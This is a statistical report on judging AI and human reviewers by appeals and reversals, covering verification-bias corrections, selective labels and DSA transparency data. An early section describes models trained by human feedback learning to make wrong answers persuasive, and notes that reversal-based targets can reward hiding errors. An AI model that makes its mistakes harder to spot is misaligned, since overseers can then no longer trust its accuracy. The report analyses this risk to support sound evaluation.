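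Batches also make chance differences larger. If the AI's 180 reversals in the running example and the human's 300 were all independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 22, and the gap of 120 would be more than five times that. If the AI's 180 came from nine faults that each produced 20 reversals, the standard error of the AI's count alone would be about 60. The gap would then be less than two standard errors, and one more or one fewer fault could change it by 20 reversals. An evaluator should therefore group reversals by cause before calculating the uncertainty of a comparison.

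### Rewarding decisions that look right

Developers who train or select an AI to produce few reversals can succeed by lowering either its error rate, e, or the share of its errors that people contest, a1. In the example, 12% × 15% = 1.8% of the AI's decisions are reversed. Reducing the error rate to 8% would lower that to 1.2%, but so would leaving the error rate at 12% and making the errors less noticeable, so that people contested only 10% of them. A target based on reversals rewards both changes equally, and the second may be easier to achieve.

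*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) demonstrated a closely related problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers people approve of. After a model was trained this way to answer questions and write programs, human evaluators missed more of its wrong answers, because it had learned to be persuasive even when it was wrong.

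The researchers also trained a model with a reward that depended only on whether its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, and unconvincing explanations led evaluators to mark themselves as unsure. Someone who judged the model by human approval could have missed the improvement. Similarly, an AI reviewer could become more accurate and still attract more appeals if its reasons became harder to follow.

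The experiments involved evaluators checking answers, not people deciding whether to appeal, and the models are now old. But the incentive does not depend on the model. It arises whenever the reward is based on how a decision looks to someone who cannot reliably tell whether it is right.

Using appeals as an alarm avoids some of this danger. Before fully launching an automated tool, Meta has it log the decisions it would have made on current content, and human reviewers assess them. After the launch, staff monitor appeals and how often they succeed. If the figures look abnormal, Meta withdraws the tool or has human reviewers label a sample of its recent decisions. This can catch a tool that suddenly annoys many users. It is less likely to catch one whose mistakes have become more convincing, because appeals would then fall. To detect that, an organisation has to check random samples even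 when nothing looks wrong.

### What the Digital Services Act reports measure

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. This overturn rate is consistent with an error rate across all decisions of 30% if the contested decisions are a fair sample, or 2.8% if the selectivity ratio is 15, as in baseball. It also combines automated and human decisions, so we can't use it to tell which are better.

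Counts of appeals and reversals are hard to interpret, as an example in Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows. Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, and Davy infers that at least some of the extra removals were unjust. The share of appeals that succeeded also more than doubled, which suggests a sharp decline in quality, but reversals per action rose much less because the number of actions had doubled too. Meta may have made twice as many mistakes at a similar error rate. Davy notes that people differ too much in how readily they appeal for appeals to settle the matter. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook had warned against using reversal rates as the only public measure of accuracy.

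Meta's automation overturn rate (reversals per decision) was 7.47% in 2024, according to PPC Land's *1,000 Meta staff process 61.4M content actions under EU's Digital Services Act*, and 4.1% in the first half of 2025. Automation may have become more accurate, or Meta may have reversed fewer of its mistakes. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. All 24 languages were above the combined 4.1%, which is possible only because that figure also covers Instagram and other kinds of enforcement. Differences between languages could come from the AI or from how readily speakers complain.

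From the second half of 2025, platforms had to use a common template and report accuracy, precision and recall for their automated systems. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the template makes it easier to compare platforms. Trujillo and colleagues collected the results, some of which are in the table.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
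|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy here is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave posts up. Because most posts break no rules, Facebook's accuracy can round to 100% even though its systems missed almost half of the violating content. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall wrongly removes about 22 posts and misses 480. It makes about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%.

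Some of the other figures do not fit together. When precision is p and recall is r, accuracy can never be lower than

1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1)

and it falls that low only if the set contains no posts that the system correctly left up. For Snapchat this minimum is 89.6%, but the company reports 84%, so no single set of decisions can have produced all three figures. TikTok's minimum is 91.7%, just under its reported 91.8%. Correctly approved posts can therefore have made up only a tiny part of the set that TikTok evaluated, although they are presumably the great majority of what its users upload.

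TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% also probably leaves out violating posts that nobody found. Social Media Today gives the same figure for the share of violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review, so TikTok may have divided what its machines removed by everything it removed. The definition of accuracy seems to have changed too. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and six months later the figure was 91.8%. A new method of calculation is a likelier explanation than a sudden tenfold increase in mistakes.

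The appeal figures allow a rough test of TikTok's reported precision of 97.6%, which means that 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. On Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same half-year. That is about 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative. The public database, which should in principle match, lists only 169.2 million actions, and the share of those is 4.2%. Both shares are above 2.4%, which gives a regulator a reason to ask how TikTok calculated its precision. They do not prove that TikTok overstated it, because some reversals may not have corrected mistakes, and the complaints may concern human decisions, earlier removals or posts that TikTok left up.

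Meta has published a better measure since late 2025. As Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, people label samples of content the company has acted on, whether or not anyone appealed. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. To count wrongful removals, Meta estimates precision separately for narrower areas, such as spam or violence, multiplies each area's error rate by its volume of removals, and adds up the results. Estimating each area separately keeps the huge volume of spam from hiding poor performance elsewhere. But according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the total combines mistakes by automated systems and by human reviewers.

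Subtracting AI errors from the total does not give a reliable human error rate with the figures Meta has published. Facebook's reported precision of 96% means that 4% of automated removals were wrong, while Meta estimates from samples that about 10% of all removals were wrong. If 81% of removals are automated, as they were in the first half of 2025, people would have to be wrong in about 36% of theirs. That result is not credible, because the 4% covers the European Union and the 10% covers the world, and Meta may not have calculated the two in the same way. The European rules require indicators of accuracy only for automated systems, so they do not provide a human error rate to compare with the AI's. Meta could produce one by sorting its labelled samples by who made each decision and comparing the two groups within each policy area.

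## Correcting with recorded data: methods from diagnostic testing

Meta can compare its reviewers because people label samples of its removals. An organisation without such samples has only the checks on its contested decisions and what its systems recorded about every case, such as the verdict, the type of case and the sum at stake. Medical researchers have long worked with similar records and have several ways to estimate what the missing checks would have found.

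### How medicine met the problem

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests that seemed promising at first had proved worthless. They found two main faults in the studies of those tests. Some studies covered too narrow a range of patients, and some let the test's result influence how doctors established the true diagnosis. The second fault includes verification bias, which occurs when doctors are more likely to order the definitive check after a positive result. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983.

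Doctors often have good reasons to do the definitive check on some patients and not others. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. If the scan finds nothing, it doesn't show surgeons where to take a tissue sample. But in a prostate study they cite, 54 of the 145 men due for the definitive check never had it, for unknown reasons.

The problem also affects medical AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most common bias in the studies it covered. Generally, only lumps that surgeons had removed had a confirmed diagnosis, so AI models trained and tested on those lumps probably perform worse than reported.

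### The Begg–Greenes correction, step by step

Suppose an AI reviewer screens 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%, so it flags 800 violations and 900 harmless posts, and it leaves up 200 violations and 8,100 harmless posts. An evaluator who doesn't know these figures checks a random half of the flagged posts and a random 2% of the rest.

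| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,700 | 8,300 |
| Posts checked | 850 | 166 |
| Violations found | 400 | 4 |
| Harmless posts found | 450 | 162 |

The naive method treats the checked posts as if they were the whole set. They include 404 violations, of which the AI flagged 400, so its sensitivity appears to be 99.0%. They also include 612 harmless posts, of which it left 162 unflagged, so its specificity appears to be 26.5%. Both figures are badly wrong because flagged posts make up 84% of the checked posts but only 17% of all posts.

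The correction restores the true proportions:

1. Find the share of violations in each checked group. It is 400/850, or 47.1%, among flagged posts and 4/166, or 2.4%, among the others.
2. Apply each share to the whole group it came from. That gives 800 violations among the 1,700 flagged posts and 200 among the 8,300 others.
3. Subtract to get the harmless posts, which number 900 and 8,100.
4. Calculate the two measures from these totals. Sensitivity is 800/1,000, or 80%, and specificity is 8,100/9,000, or 90%.

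In general, let F be the number of flagged cases and f the share of violations among those checked, and let U and u be the same quantities for unflagged cases. Then

sensitivity = F × f / (F × f + U × u)

specificity = U × (1 − u) / (U × (1 − u) + F × (1 − f))

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, needs no correction here. It is 47.1% both among the checked posts and among all flagged posts, because the evaluator chose at random which posts to check within each group.

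Errors of this size are not unusual. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) simulated checks on algorithms that search health records for a disease. On average, the naive method overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points and understated specificity by 38. If evaluators check unflagged cases more often than flagged ones, the naive method instead understates sensitivity and overstates specificity, as de Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues (2012) explain in *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses*.

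### An estimate that rests on four posts

The corrected sensitivity of 80% depends on 4 missed violations found among 166 checks. Each one represents 50 in the full set, so finding a few more or fewer by chance would change the estimate a lot.

| Missed violations found in 166 checks | Estimated total missed | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 89% |
| 4 | 200 | 80% |
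| 8 | 400 | 67% |

If the AI misses 200 violations, a random sample of 166 unflagged posts will contain 2 or fewer of them about 23% of the time, and 8 or more about 5% of the time. If the sample contains 4, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 61% to 94%, even ignoring the uncertainty about the flagged posts. Specificity hardly changes, because a few hundred posts make little difference to a total of about 8,100.

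Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, tested how well the correction works with so few misses. They simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a random person with the disease than to a random person without it. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The true AUC in the simulation was 0.750.

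They then hid most of the diagnoses. About 10% of people had the definitive check, and the chance of having it rose from 0.6% for the lowest tenth of test scores to 34% for the highest. Only the score affected a person's chance of being checked, so the conditions were ideal for the correction. Even so, five random selections from the same 5,000 people gave corrected AUCs from 0.550, close to useless, to 0.852. The number of missed cases found among people with below-median scores ranged from 0 to 4.

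Cronin and Vickers repeated the simulation 2,000 times for each of several checking patterns:

| Share of people checked | Pattern of checks | Range of the middle 95% of estimates | How often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 10% | Mostly high scores | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 60% | Mostly high scores | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
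| 10% | Spread more evenly | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost no low scores | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

About 500 well-spread checks gave better estimates than 3,000 that left out low scores. The corrected estimates in the second row averaged 0.758, which is about right, but any single study could be far off. According to Cronin and Vickers, such a study of 5,000 people is about as precise as a fully checked study of 100.

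The confidence intervals were too narrow because Cronin and Vickers calculated them with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data and measures how much the results vary. If the data contain no misses, the new samples won't either, and every one will give a sensitivity of 100%. A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after checking 122 of 435 women and finding no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

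The method is much steadier when there are more misses. In a heart study that found 32 misses, the corrected sensitivity was 65%, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed it only to 68% or 62%. An evaluator should therefore report any corrected sensitivity together with the number of misses found.

### Weighting and imputation

Inverse probability weighting is another way to get the same answer. It weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked. In the example, a flagged post had a 50% chance and counts as 2 posts, while an unflagged post had a 2% chance and counts as 50. The 400 violations found among flagged posts then count as 800, and the 4 found among unflagged posts count as 200, so the sensitivity is again 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

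Weighting is fragile when some cases have little or no chance of being checked. A case with a 0.1% chance of a check would count as 1,000 cases, so one mistaken label could badly distort the estimate. A case with no chance of a check can't be given a weight. If nobody ever contests an approval, neither weighting nor the Begg–Greenes formula can estimate how many approvals are wrong.

Multiple imputation fills in the missing verdicts with plausible guesses. In the example, the software would give each of the 8,134 unchecked, unflagged posts about a 2.4% chance of being marked a violation, and each of the 850 unchecked, flagged posts about a 47% chance. It would then calculate sensitivity and specificity as if every verdict were real. After many repetitions with fresh guesses, the average is the estimate, and the variation between repetitions adds to its margin of error. The software also has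 to vary the 2.4% between repetitions, because a rate based on 4 misses in 166 checks is uncertain.

An earlier paper had claimed that Begg–Greenes gave biased results even in simple situations and that imputation did better. De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, traced the difference to a computational error and found the two methods gave similar results. The methods also agree on real data. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle tests for breast cancer, the naive sensitivity was 97%, and the corrected sensitivity was 86% with Begg–Greenes and 87% with imputation.

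*Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011) compared the methods on records from 1,292 patients in a thrombosis study, after deleting some diagnoses in various ways. Both methods worked well when the reason for the missing diagnoses was known. The paper recommends imputation when the reason is complex or unknown, because imputation can easily use many recorded details at once.

Imputation results still depend on the model used. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the corrections to a comparison of three prostate screening tests, much as an evaluator might compare a human and an AI. One version of imputation predicted no significant cancers among the unchecked men, so its corrected sensitivities were about the same as the uncorrected ones.

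### Using case type, stakes and confidence

The chance of a check may depend on more than whether a case was flagged. For example, people may contest large refusals more often than small ones, and staff may look again at decisions the reviewer was unsure about. The correction can use any such detail that the organisation recorded for every case. This excludes the text of complaints, because uncontested cases have none.

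With one or two details about each case, an evaluator can apply the Begg–Greenes steps separately to each combination and add up the results. With more details, the groups soon become too small. Five case types, three bands of stakes, four levels of confidence and two verdicts make 120 groups, so the human's 480 contested decisions in the running example would average four per group. A regression model is then more practical. For weighting, it predicts each case's chance of being checked, and for imputation, the chance that the decision was wrong.

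*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) recommends a doubly robust method for tests that give a score. The method combines both models, and its estimates approach the truth as the data grow if either model is right. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adapt the idea to cases where an AI has rated every item and people have rated only some.

Two models give two chances to describe the records correctly, but neither can include a reason for checking that nobody recorded.

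### What all these methods assume

Each of these corrections assumes that, among cases with the same recorded details, the chance of a check doesn't depend on the truth. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a confusing name because the checks can be very uneven. In the example with 10,000 posts, flagged posts were 25 times as likely to be checked as unflagged ones, but the assumption still held because the evaluator chose at random within each group. For contested decisions, the assumption means that the selectivity ratio is 1 within every recorded group.

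Alonzo describes a real case in which this is doubtful. Doctors gave 487 patients with chest pain an ultrasound scan of the heart, then sent 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative for the definitive check. The naive sensitivity was 74.1% and the naive specificity was 65.0%. No pattern of disease among the unchecked patients would make both figures correct, so at least one of them must be wrong.

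The Begg–Greenes estimates were 24.0% and 94.4%, but they may also be wrong. Of the 28 patients who had a negative scan and went on to the definitive check, 15 had heart disease. The correction assumes that the same share, 54%, of the other 379 patients with negative scans had it too. If the doctors picked those 28 because something else worried them, the share among the other 379 was lower and the scan was better than the corrected estimates suggest.

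Begg–Greenes and imputation both make the assumption, so their agreement is not evidence that it holds. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, applied several methods to data from 2,688 patients who had another kind of heart scan, 471 of whom had the definitive check.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 97.5% | 14.4% |
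| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Begg–Greenes, using age | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| A model that lets the chance of a check depend on the disease | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The last method also makes assumptions, and we cannot tell from the data which row is closest to the truth. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test the shared assumption with the data at hand, because the test would require the missing information.

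### Why contested decisions break the assumption

People who contest a decision often know things that aren't in the file. A patient knows how ill they feel, and someone who posted a joke knows it was a joke. They use this knowledge to decide whether to contest, so wrong decisions reach the checking body more often than right ones that look identical in the records.

In the running example, the checking body reversed 300 of the human's 480 contested decisions, or 62.5%. With no recorded details to use, the correction treats the contested decisions as a representative sample of all 10,000, so the corrected error rate is just the overturn rate. That gives an estimate of 6,250 mistakes for the human, who made 1,000. For the AI, the rate is 50.6%, which gives about 5,060 mistakes instead of 1,200. The corrected rates still make the AI look more accurate than the human, although it made more mistakes.

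Correcting refusals and approvals separately helps only a little. If people contest only refusals, the correction applies the 62.5% to the human's 2,000 refusals and estimates 1,250 wrongful ones, when the true number is 500. It can't estimate the number of wrongful approvals, which is also 500.

The same thing happens with real records. The correction would put the error rate at 54% for baseball umpires, instead of about 7%, and at about 75% for Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, instead of about 13%.

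In the running example, a mistake by the human raises the odds of a contest by a factor of 21. Much weaker links between checks and the truth can also distort results. In one of their simulations, Tang and colleagues raised the odds of a check by a factor of only 1.2 for patients who had the disease. This biased the estimates of sensitivity and made the confidence intervals miss the true value more often.

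*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that unrecorded reasons for testing can reverse a ranking. When a patient has a normal ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), doctors might order an invasive heart test only if symptoms or blood tests worry them. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a high risk of disease, and a model trained on them wrongly learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of high risk.

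In their simulation, such a model had an AUC of 0.378 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. Weighting by the chance of a test, estimated from the ECG signal alone, left the AUC at 0.378. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on a clinical sign missing from the model's inputs, raised it to 0.638. An organisation that uses appeal results to train an AI to spot mistakes could run into the same problem, because people whose refusals look sound on file will mostly appeal only if they know something the file doesn't show.

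### How to spot the failure

If the assumption holds, uncontested decisions are wrong as often as contested ones with the same recorded details. An evaluator can look for a large failure of the assumption by checking a few uncontested decisions. With no details to use, the correction predicts that 12 or 13 of a random 20 uncontested decisions by the human will be wrong. But only 700 of the 9,520 uncontested decisions are wrong, so a random 20 would typically contain one or two errors. Twenty checks are too few to measure the error rate precisely, but they are enough to rule out 62.5%.

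A change in how often people contest decisions also tests the assumption. If it holds, a new fee or a simpler form would change the number of contests but not the overturn rate among similar cases. The assumption fails this test in baseball, where the overturn rate drops sharply late in the game, when players challenge on weaker evidence.

De Groot and colleagues also advise researchers to compare checked and unchecked patients on everything recorded about them. The larger these differences, the more the estimate relies on the model. Small differences are only partly reassuring, because the groups may still differ in ways nobody recorded.

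### When rich records are enough

Correcting for a detail that affects only how often people contest does not help. Suppose 2,000 of the human's decisions involve large sums and 8,000 involve small ones, and 10% of each group are wrong. People contest 90% of wrong decisions and 6% of right ones when the sums are large, and 15% and 1% when they are small. The totals are the same as before, 300 reversals and 180 decisions upheld. The overturn rate is 62.5% in both groups, so correcting for the size of the sums changes nothing.

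The records have to predict the mistakes themselves. Suppose the human noted a level of confidence for each decision, and that people's choices to contest happen to follow it so closely that nothing else matters:

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 760 | 9,240 |
| Wrong decisions | 580 | 420 |
| Chance of a contest, whether the decision is right or wrong | 51% | 1% |
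| Contested and reversed | 296 | 4 |
| Contested and upheld | 92 | 88 |
| Estimated wrong decisions | 580 | 402 |

The corrected estimate is now 982 mistakes, close to the true 1,000. The difference comes from rounding the number of contests to whole numbers. Much of the estimate again depends on just four reversals among the 92 contested high-confidence decisions. If the checking body had reversed eight, the estimate would be about 1,380.

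Records this informative are implausible. The human was wrong in 76% of the 760 low-confidence decisions, so the organisation could reverse them all without reading them and cut the total number of mistakes from 1,000 to 600. Whenever the assumption holds and the overturn rate is high, some recorded group must have a high error rate, because the overturn rate is then an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by the number of contests in each. An overturn rate of 62.5% requires at least one group in which 62.5% or more of the decisions are wrong. An organisation that finds such a group implausible shouldn't trust the corrected error rate.

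The methods are much more trustworthy when the people who choose the cases know only what is in the records. For example, a compliance team might recheck every payment above $10,000 and a random 5% of the rest. The evaluator then knows each payment's chance of being checked and can use exact weights to correct for the more frequent checks on large payments. If staff use their own judgement to pick cases from a file, the correction can still work if the organisation keeps everything they saw, including free-text notes. The assumption would fail if their choices were also influenced by something unrecorded, such as a phone call from an angry customer that nobody logged.

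## Correcting when the reasons for contesting are unrecorded

People often contest decisions for unrecorded reasons, so an evaluator needs methods that allow for them. Many of these methods come from research on bail, because bail judges also act on information that isn't in the case file, such as how a defendant behaves in court.

If a judge denies release, the court can't learn whether the defendant would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and Schubert and colleagues describe it as closely related to verification bias. Banks have the same problem because they see repayments only from applicants they approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

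In bail, the judge's decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a known outcome. With contested decisions, the reviewer decides the case, and then the person affected decides whether anyone checks it. This makes evaluation harder in one way, because even among refusals only some decisions have a label. But it also creates an opportunity, because an organisation can change how many people contest without changing the decisions.

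### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to a lenient judge and 100 to a strict one.

1. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 fail to appear.
2. The evaluator takes the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since the court knows what each of them did.
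3. The algorithm ranks those 90 by risk and "detains" the 20 riskiest. That leaves 70 released, the same number as for the strict judge.
4. The evaluator counts the failures among the remaining 70. If 12 of the 20 riskiest had failed to appear, 6 failures remain.

With 70 defendants released, the strict judge has 10 failures and the algorithm has 6. The evaluator does not need to guess what the lenient judge's 10 detained defendants would have done, because they stay detained. It also does not matter that the judges saw things the algorithm did not, because random assignment gives both judges similar defendants.

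The method requires random or nearly random assignment and judges who differ in leniency. The evaluator can only test the algorithm at release rates below the lenient judge's, because the test can add to that judge's detentions but not reverse them. The test therefore evaluates the lenient judge and the algorithm combined. An algorithm working alone might have released some of the 10 whom the judge detained.

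In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City. They used contraction to compare it with stricter judges, and the algorithm did better. In their wider simulations, it could have cut crime (here mainly failure to appear) by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. These simulations are less certain than contraction because they release some people whom judges had detained, so they rely on estimates of how those people would have behaved.

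Contraction can't help with cases that every judge treats alike. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. They suggest treating the experts' verdict as correct when experts almost always agree. They tried this on calls to a child-protection hotline, using the staff's verdict wherever the estimated chance of an investigation was below 5%. This seems reasonable for trained staff, but not for appeals, since people rarely have a motive to contest a wrongful approval.

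### Changing how many people contest

In an appeals record, the nearest equivalent of a lenient judge is a group of people who contest a large share of decisions. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, use police searches to explain why such a group is useful. If officers search only people who behave suspiciously, and nobody records the behaviour, the results overstate how many people carry contraband. This distortion disappears for any group in which officers search everyone.

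An evaluator therefore needs something that changes how often people contest decisions without affecting the decisions themselves or the checking body's rulings. Statisticians call this an instrument. A randomly assigned fee waiver, longer deadline, clearer notice or adviser could serve as one.

Suppose the organisation in the running example randomly chooses, after each decision, whether to offer the person an adviser. With an adviser, people contest 80% of the human's wrong decisions, 70% of the AI's wrong decisions, and 30% of each reviewer's correct decisions.

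| | Human, no adviser | Human, adviser | AI, no adviser | AI, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests per 100 decisions | 4.8 | 35.0 | 3.6 | 34.8 |
| Reversals per 100 decisions | 3.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Overturn rate | 62.5% | 22.9% | 50.6% | 24.1% |

With advisers, both figures correctly show that the AI is worse. Because advisers were assigned at random, each reviewer's error rate is about the same with and without one. The higher minimum therefore applies to all of that reviewer's decisions, so the human is wrong at least 8.0% of the time and the AI at least 8.4%.

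The extra contests also help set a maximum for each judge's error rate. For the human, advisers added 30.2 contests per 100 decisions, and the checking body reversed 5.0 of them, or 16.6%. If the 65 decisions per 100 that nobody contested, even with an adviser, are wrong no more often than that, the human's error rate is at most 8.0% + 65% × 16.6% = 18.8%. The same calculation gives at most 22.2% for the AI. It assumes that advisers only added contests, so these maximums could be wrong if advisers also talked some people out of contesting.

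Advisers are a risky instrument because they may find new documents or argue the case better, which would increase reversals even if the number of mistakes stayed the same. A longer deadline has a similar problem, since it gives people time to gather evidence. A fee waiver is safer because it leaves the file unchanged. The organisation should assign any instrument after the decision and hide it from both the reviewer and the checking body. Otherwise the reviewer might decide differently when a challenge is likely, as tennis umpires did once players could challenge their calls.

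### Selection models

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s that models the choice to contest and the outcome together. In a version for appeals, each decision has two equations:

a person contests if γ·x + δ·z + u > 0

the decision is wrong if β·x + v > 0

x stands for the recorded details of the case, and γ and β are the weights on them. The instrument is z, for example 1 if the person had an adviser and 0 if not, and δ is its effect on contesting. The last terms, u and v, stand for everything unrecorded that makes a contest (u) or a mistake (v) more likely. The model assumes that u and v follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. If ρ is zero, the corrections from diagnostic testing are enough. If ρ is positive, people contest more readily when the decision is wrong in ways the file does not show.

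Without an instrument, the model has little to go on. The human's original record, with 4.8% of decisions contested and 62.5% of those reversed, fits all of these combinations equally well:

| Correlation (ρ) | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.7 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

Recorded details can help choose among these rows, but that help depends mostly on the assumed bell curves. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that without further constraints, the data identify the model only weakly.

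The instrument is also called the excluded variable, because it appears in the equation for contesting but not in the one for mistakes. If ρ were zero, advisers would increase the number of contests but leave the overturn rate unchanged. In the example, the human's overturn rate falls from 62.5% to 22.9%, and the size of that fall indicates how large ρ is. Fitting the model to the cases with and without advisers gives error rates of about 9% for the human and 11% for the AI, compared with true rates of 10% and 12%. The estimates are slightly off because contests in the example don't follow the bell curves exactly.

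These results depend heavily on the exclusion being correct. Suppose advisers win two more reversals per 100 of the human's decisions by finding new documents, while the number of contests stays the same. The AI's online form has already collected every document, so the AI's figures don't change. The estimate for the human rises to about 12%, above the AI's 11%, so the ranking is wrong again, and nothing in the model's output would show it.

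### Estimating how many patents would fall in court

*Where's the Innovation* (Miller, 2013) uses a selection model to estimate how many American patents courts would invalidate if all of them were litigated. In this report's terms, the patent office is the reviewer, a court ruling on a patent's validity is the check, and an invalidated patent is a reversal. Miller collected 980 patents from 579 lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2010 in which courts ruled on whether the invention was new and not obvious. For each patent, Miller added two others with the same application date that had not faced such a ruling.

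Courts at least partly invalidated 37% of the litigated patents. Miller estimated that they would do the same to 28% of all patents.

| Type of patent | Estimated share that courts would at least partly invalidate |
|---|---|
| All patents | 28% |
| Medical | 20% |
| Software, excluding business methods | 39% |
| Business methods | 56% |
| Owned by licensing firms | 61% |

The two overall figures imply a selectivity ratio of about 1.5, far below the estimates for baseball and Medicare Advantage. This may be because patent owners start most of these lawsuits and don't want to expose weak patents. When the alleged infringer sued first, courts invalidated 47% of the patents, compared with 36% in the other cases.

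Miller's excluded variable was whether a patent had a foreign owner. Miller reasoned that foreign owners take fewer cases to a ruling because litigation costs them more, but that their patents should be as likely as others to survive a ruling. Foreign-owned patents were indeed much less likely to face a ruling, and among litigated patents, foreign ownership did not predict invalidity.

That second finding is ambiguous. If higher costs made foreign owners more selective, their litigated patents should have been stronger than other owners'. The lack of a difference could mean that there was little selection on unrecorded reasons. It could also mean that foreign-owned patents are weaker in general and that selection offset this, in which case foreign ownership was not a valid instrument.

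Miller's estimate of ρ was not significantly different from zero, and the corrected and uncorrected models gave similar results. The fall from 37% to 28% may therefore be due more to recorded differences, such as the kinds of patent that reach court, than to unrecorded ones. Marco (2004), in *The Selection Effects (and Lack Thereof) in Patent Litigation*, used a similar model but found substantial selection bias in rulings on validity. Relying on a single specification is risky when similar models can give such different results.

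Even a perfect correction to the 28% figure would not give the patent office's error rate, because American courts presume that a patent is valid and require "clear and convincing evidence" to strike it down. They may therefore uphold some patents that the office should have refused.

### Narrowing the range one assumption at a time

An evaluator who has no convincing instrument can report a range instead of a single estimate, an approach the economist Charles Manski developed and called partial identification. The evaluator starts with the range that follows from the recorded data alone, then adds one assumption at a time. Readers can see how much each assumption narrows the range and stop at the last one they believe.

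If uncontested decisions in the running example are wrong no more often than contested ones, each error rate is at most the corresponding overturn rate, as explained earlier. A stronger assumption is that the selectivity ratio lies between 5 and 20. Dividing the human's overturn odds of 1.67 by 5 gives error odds of 0.33, or an error rate of 25.0%, and dividing by 20 gives an error rate of 7.7%. That range of ratios fits the best estimates for baseball and Medicare Advantage but excludes the ratio of about 3 suggested by American court appeals, so it needs to be justified in each new setting.

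Outside knowledge about the cases can also improve the estimates. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, about half of whom had a mammogram within ten years. Of those who had one, 3% were diagnosed with breast cancer. The rate for all such women is about 2% according to published statistics, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among those who had no mammogram. In tests on artificial data, adding a known overall rate made the model's estimates more accurate.

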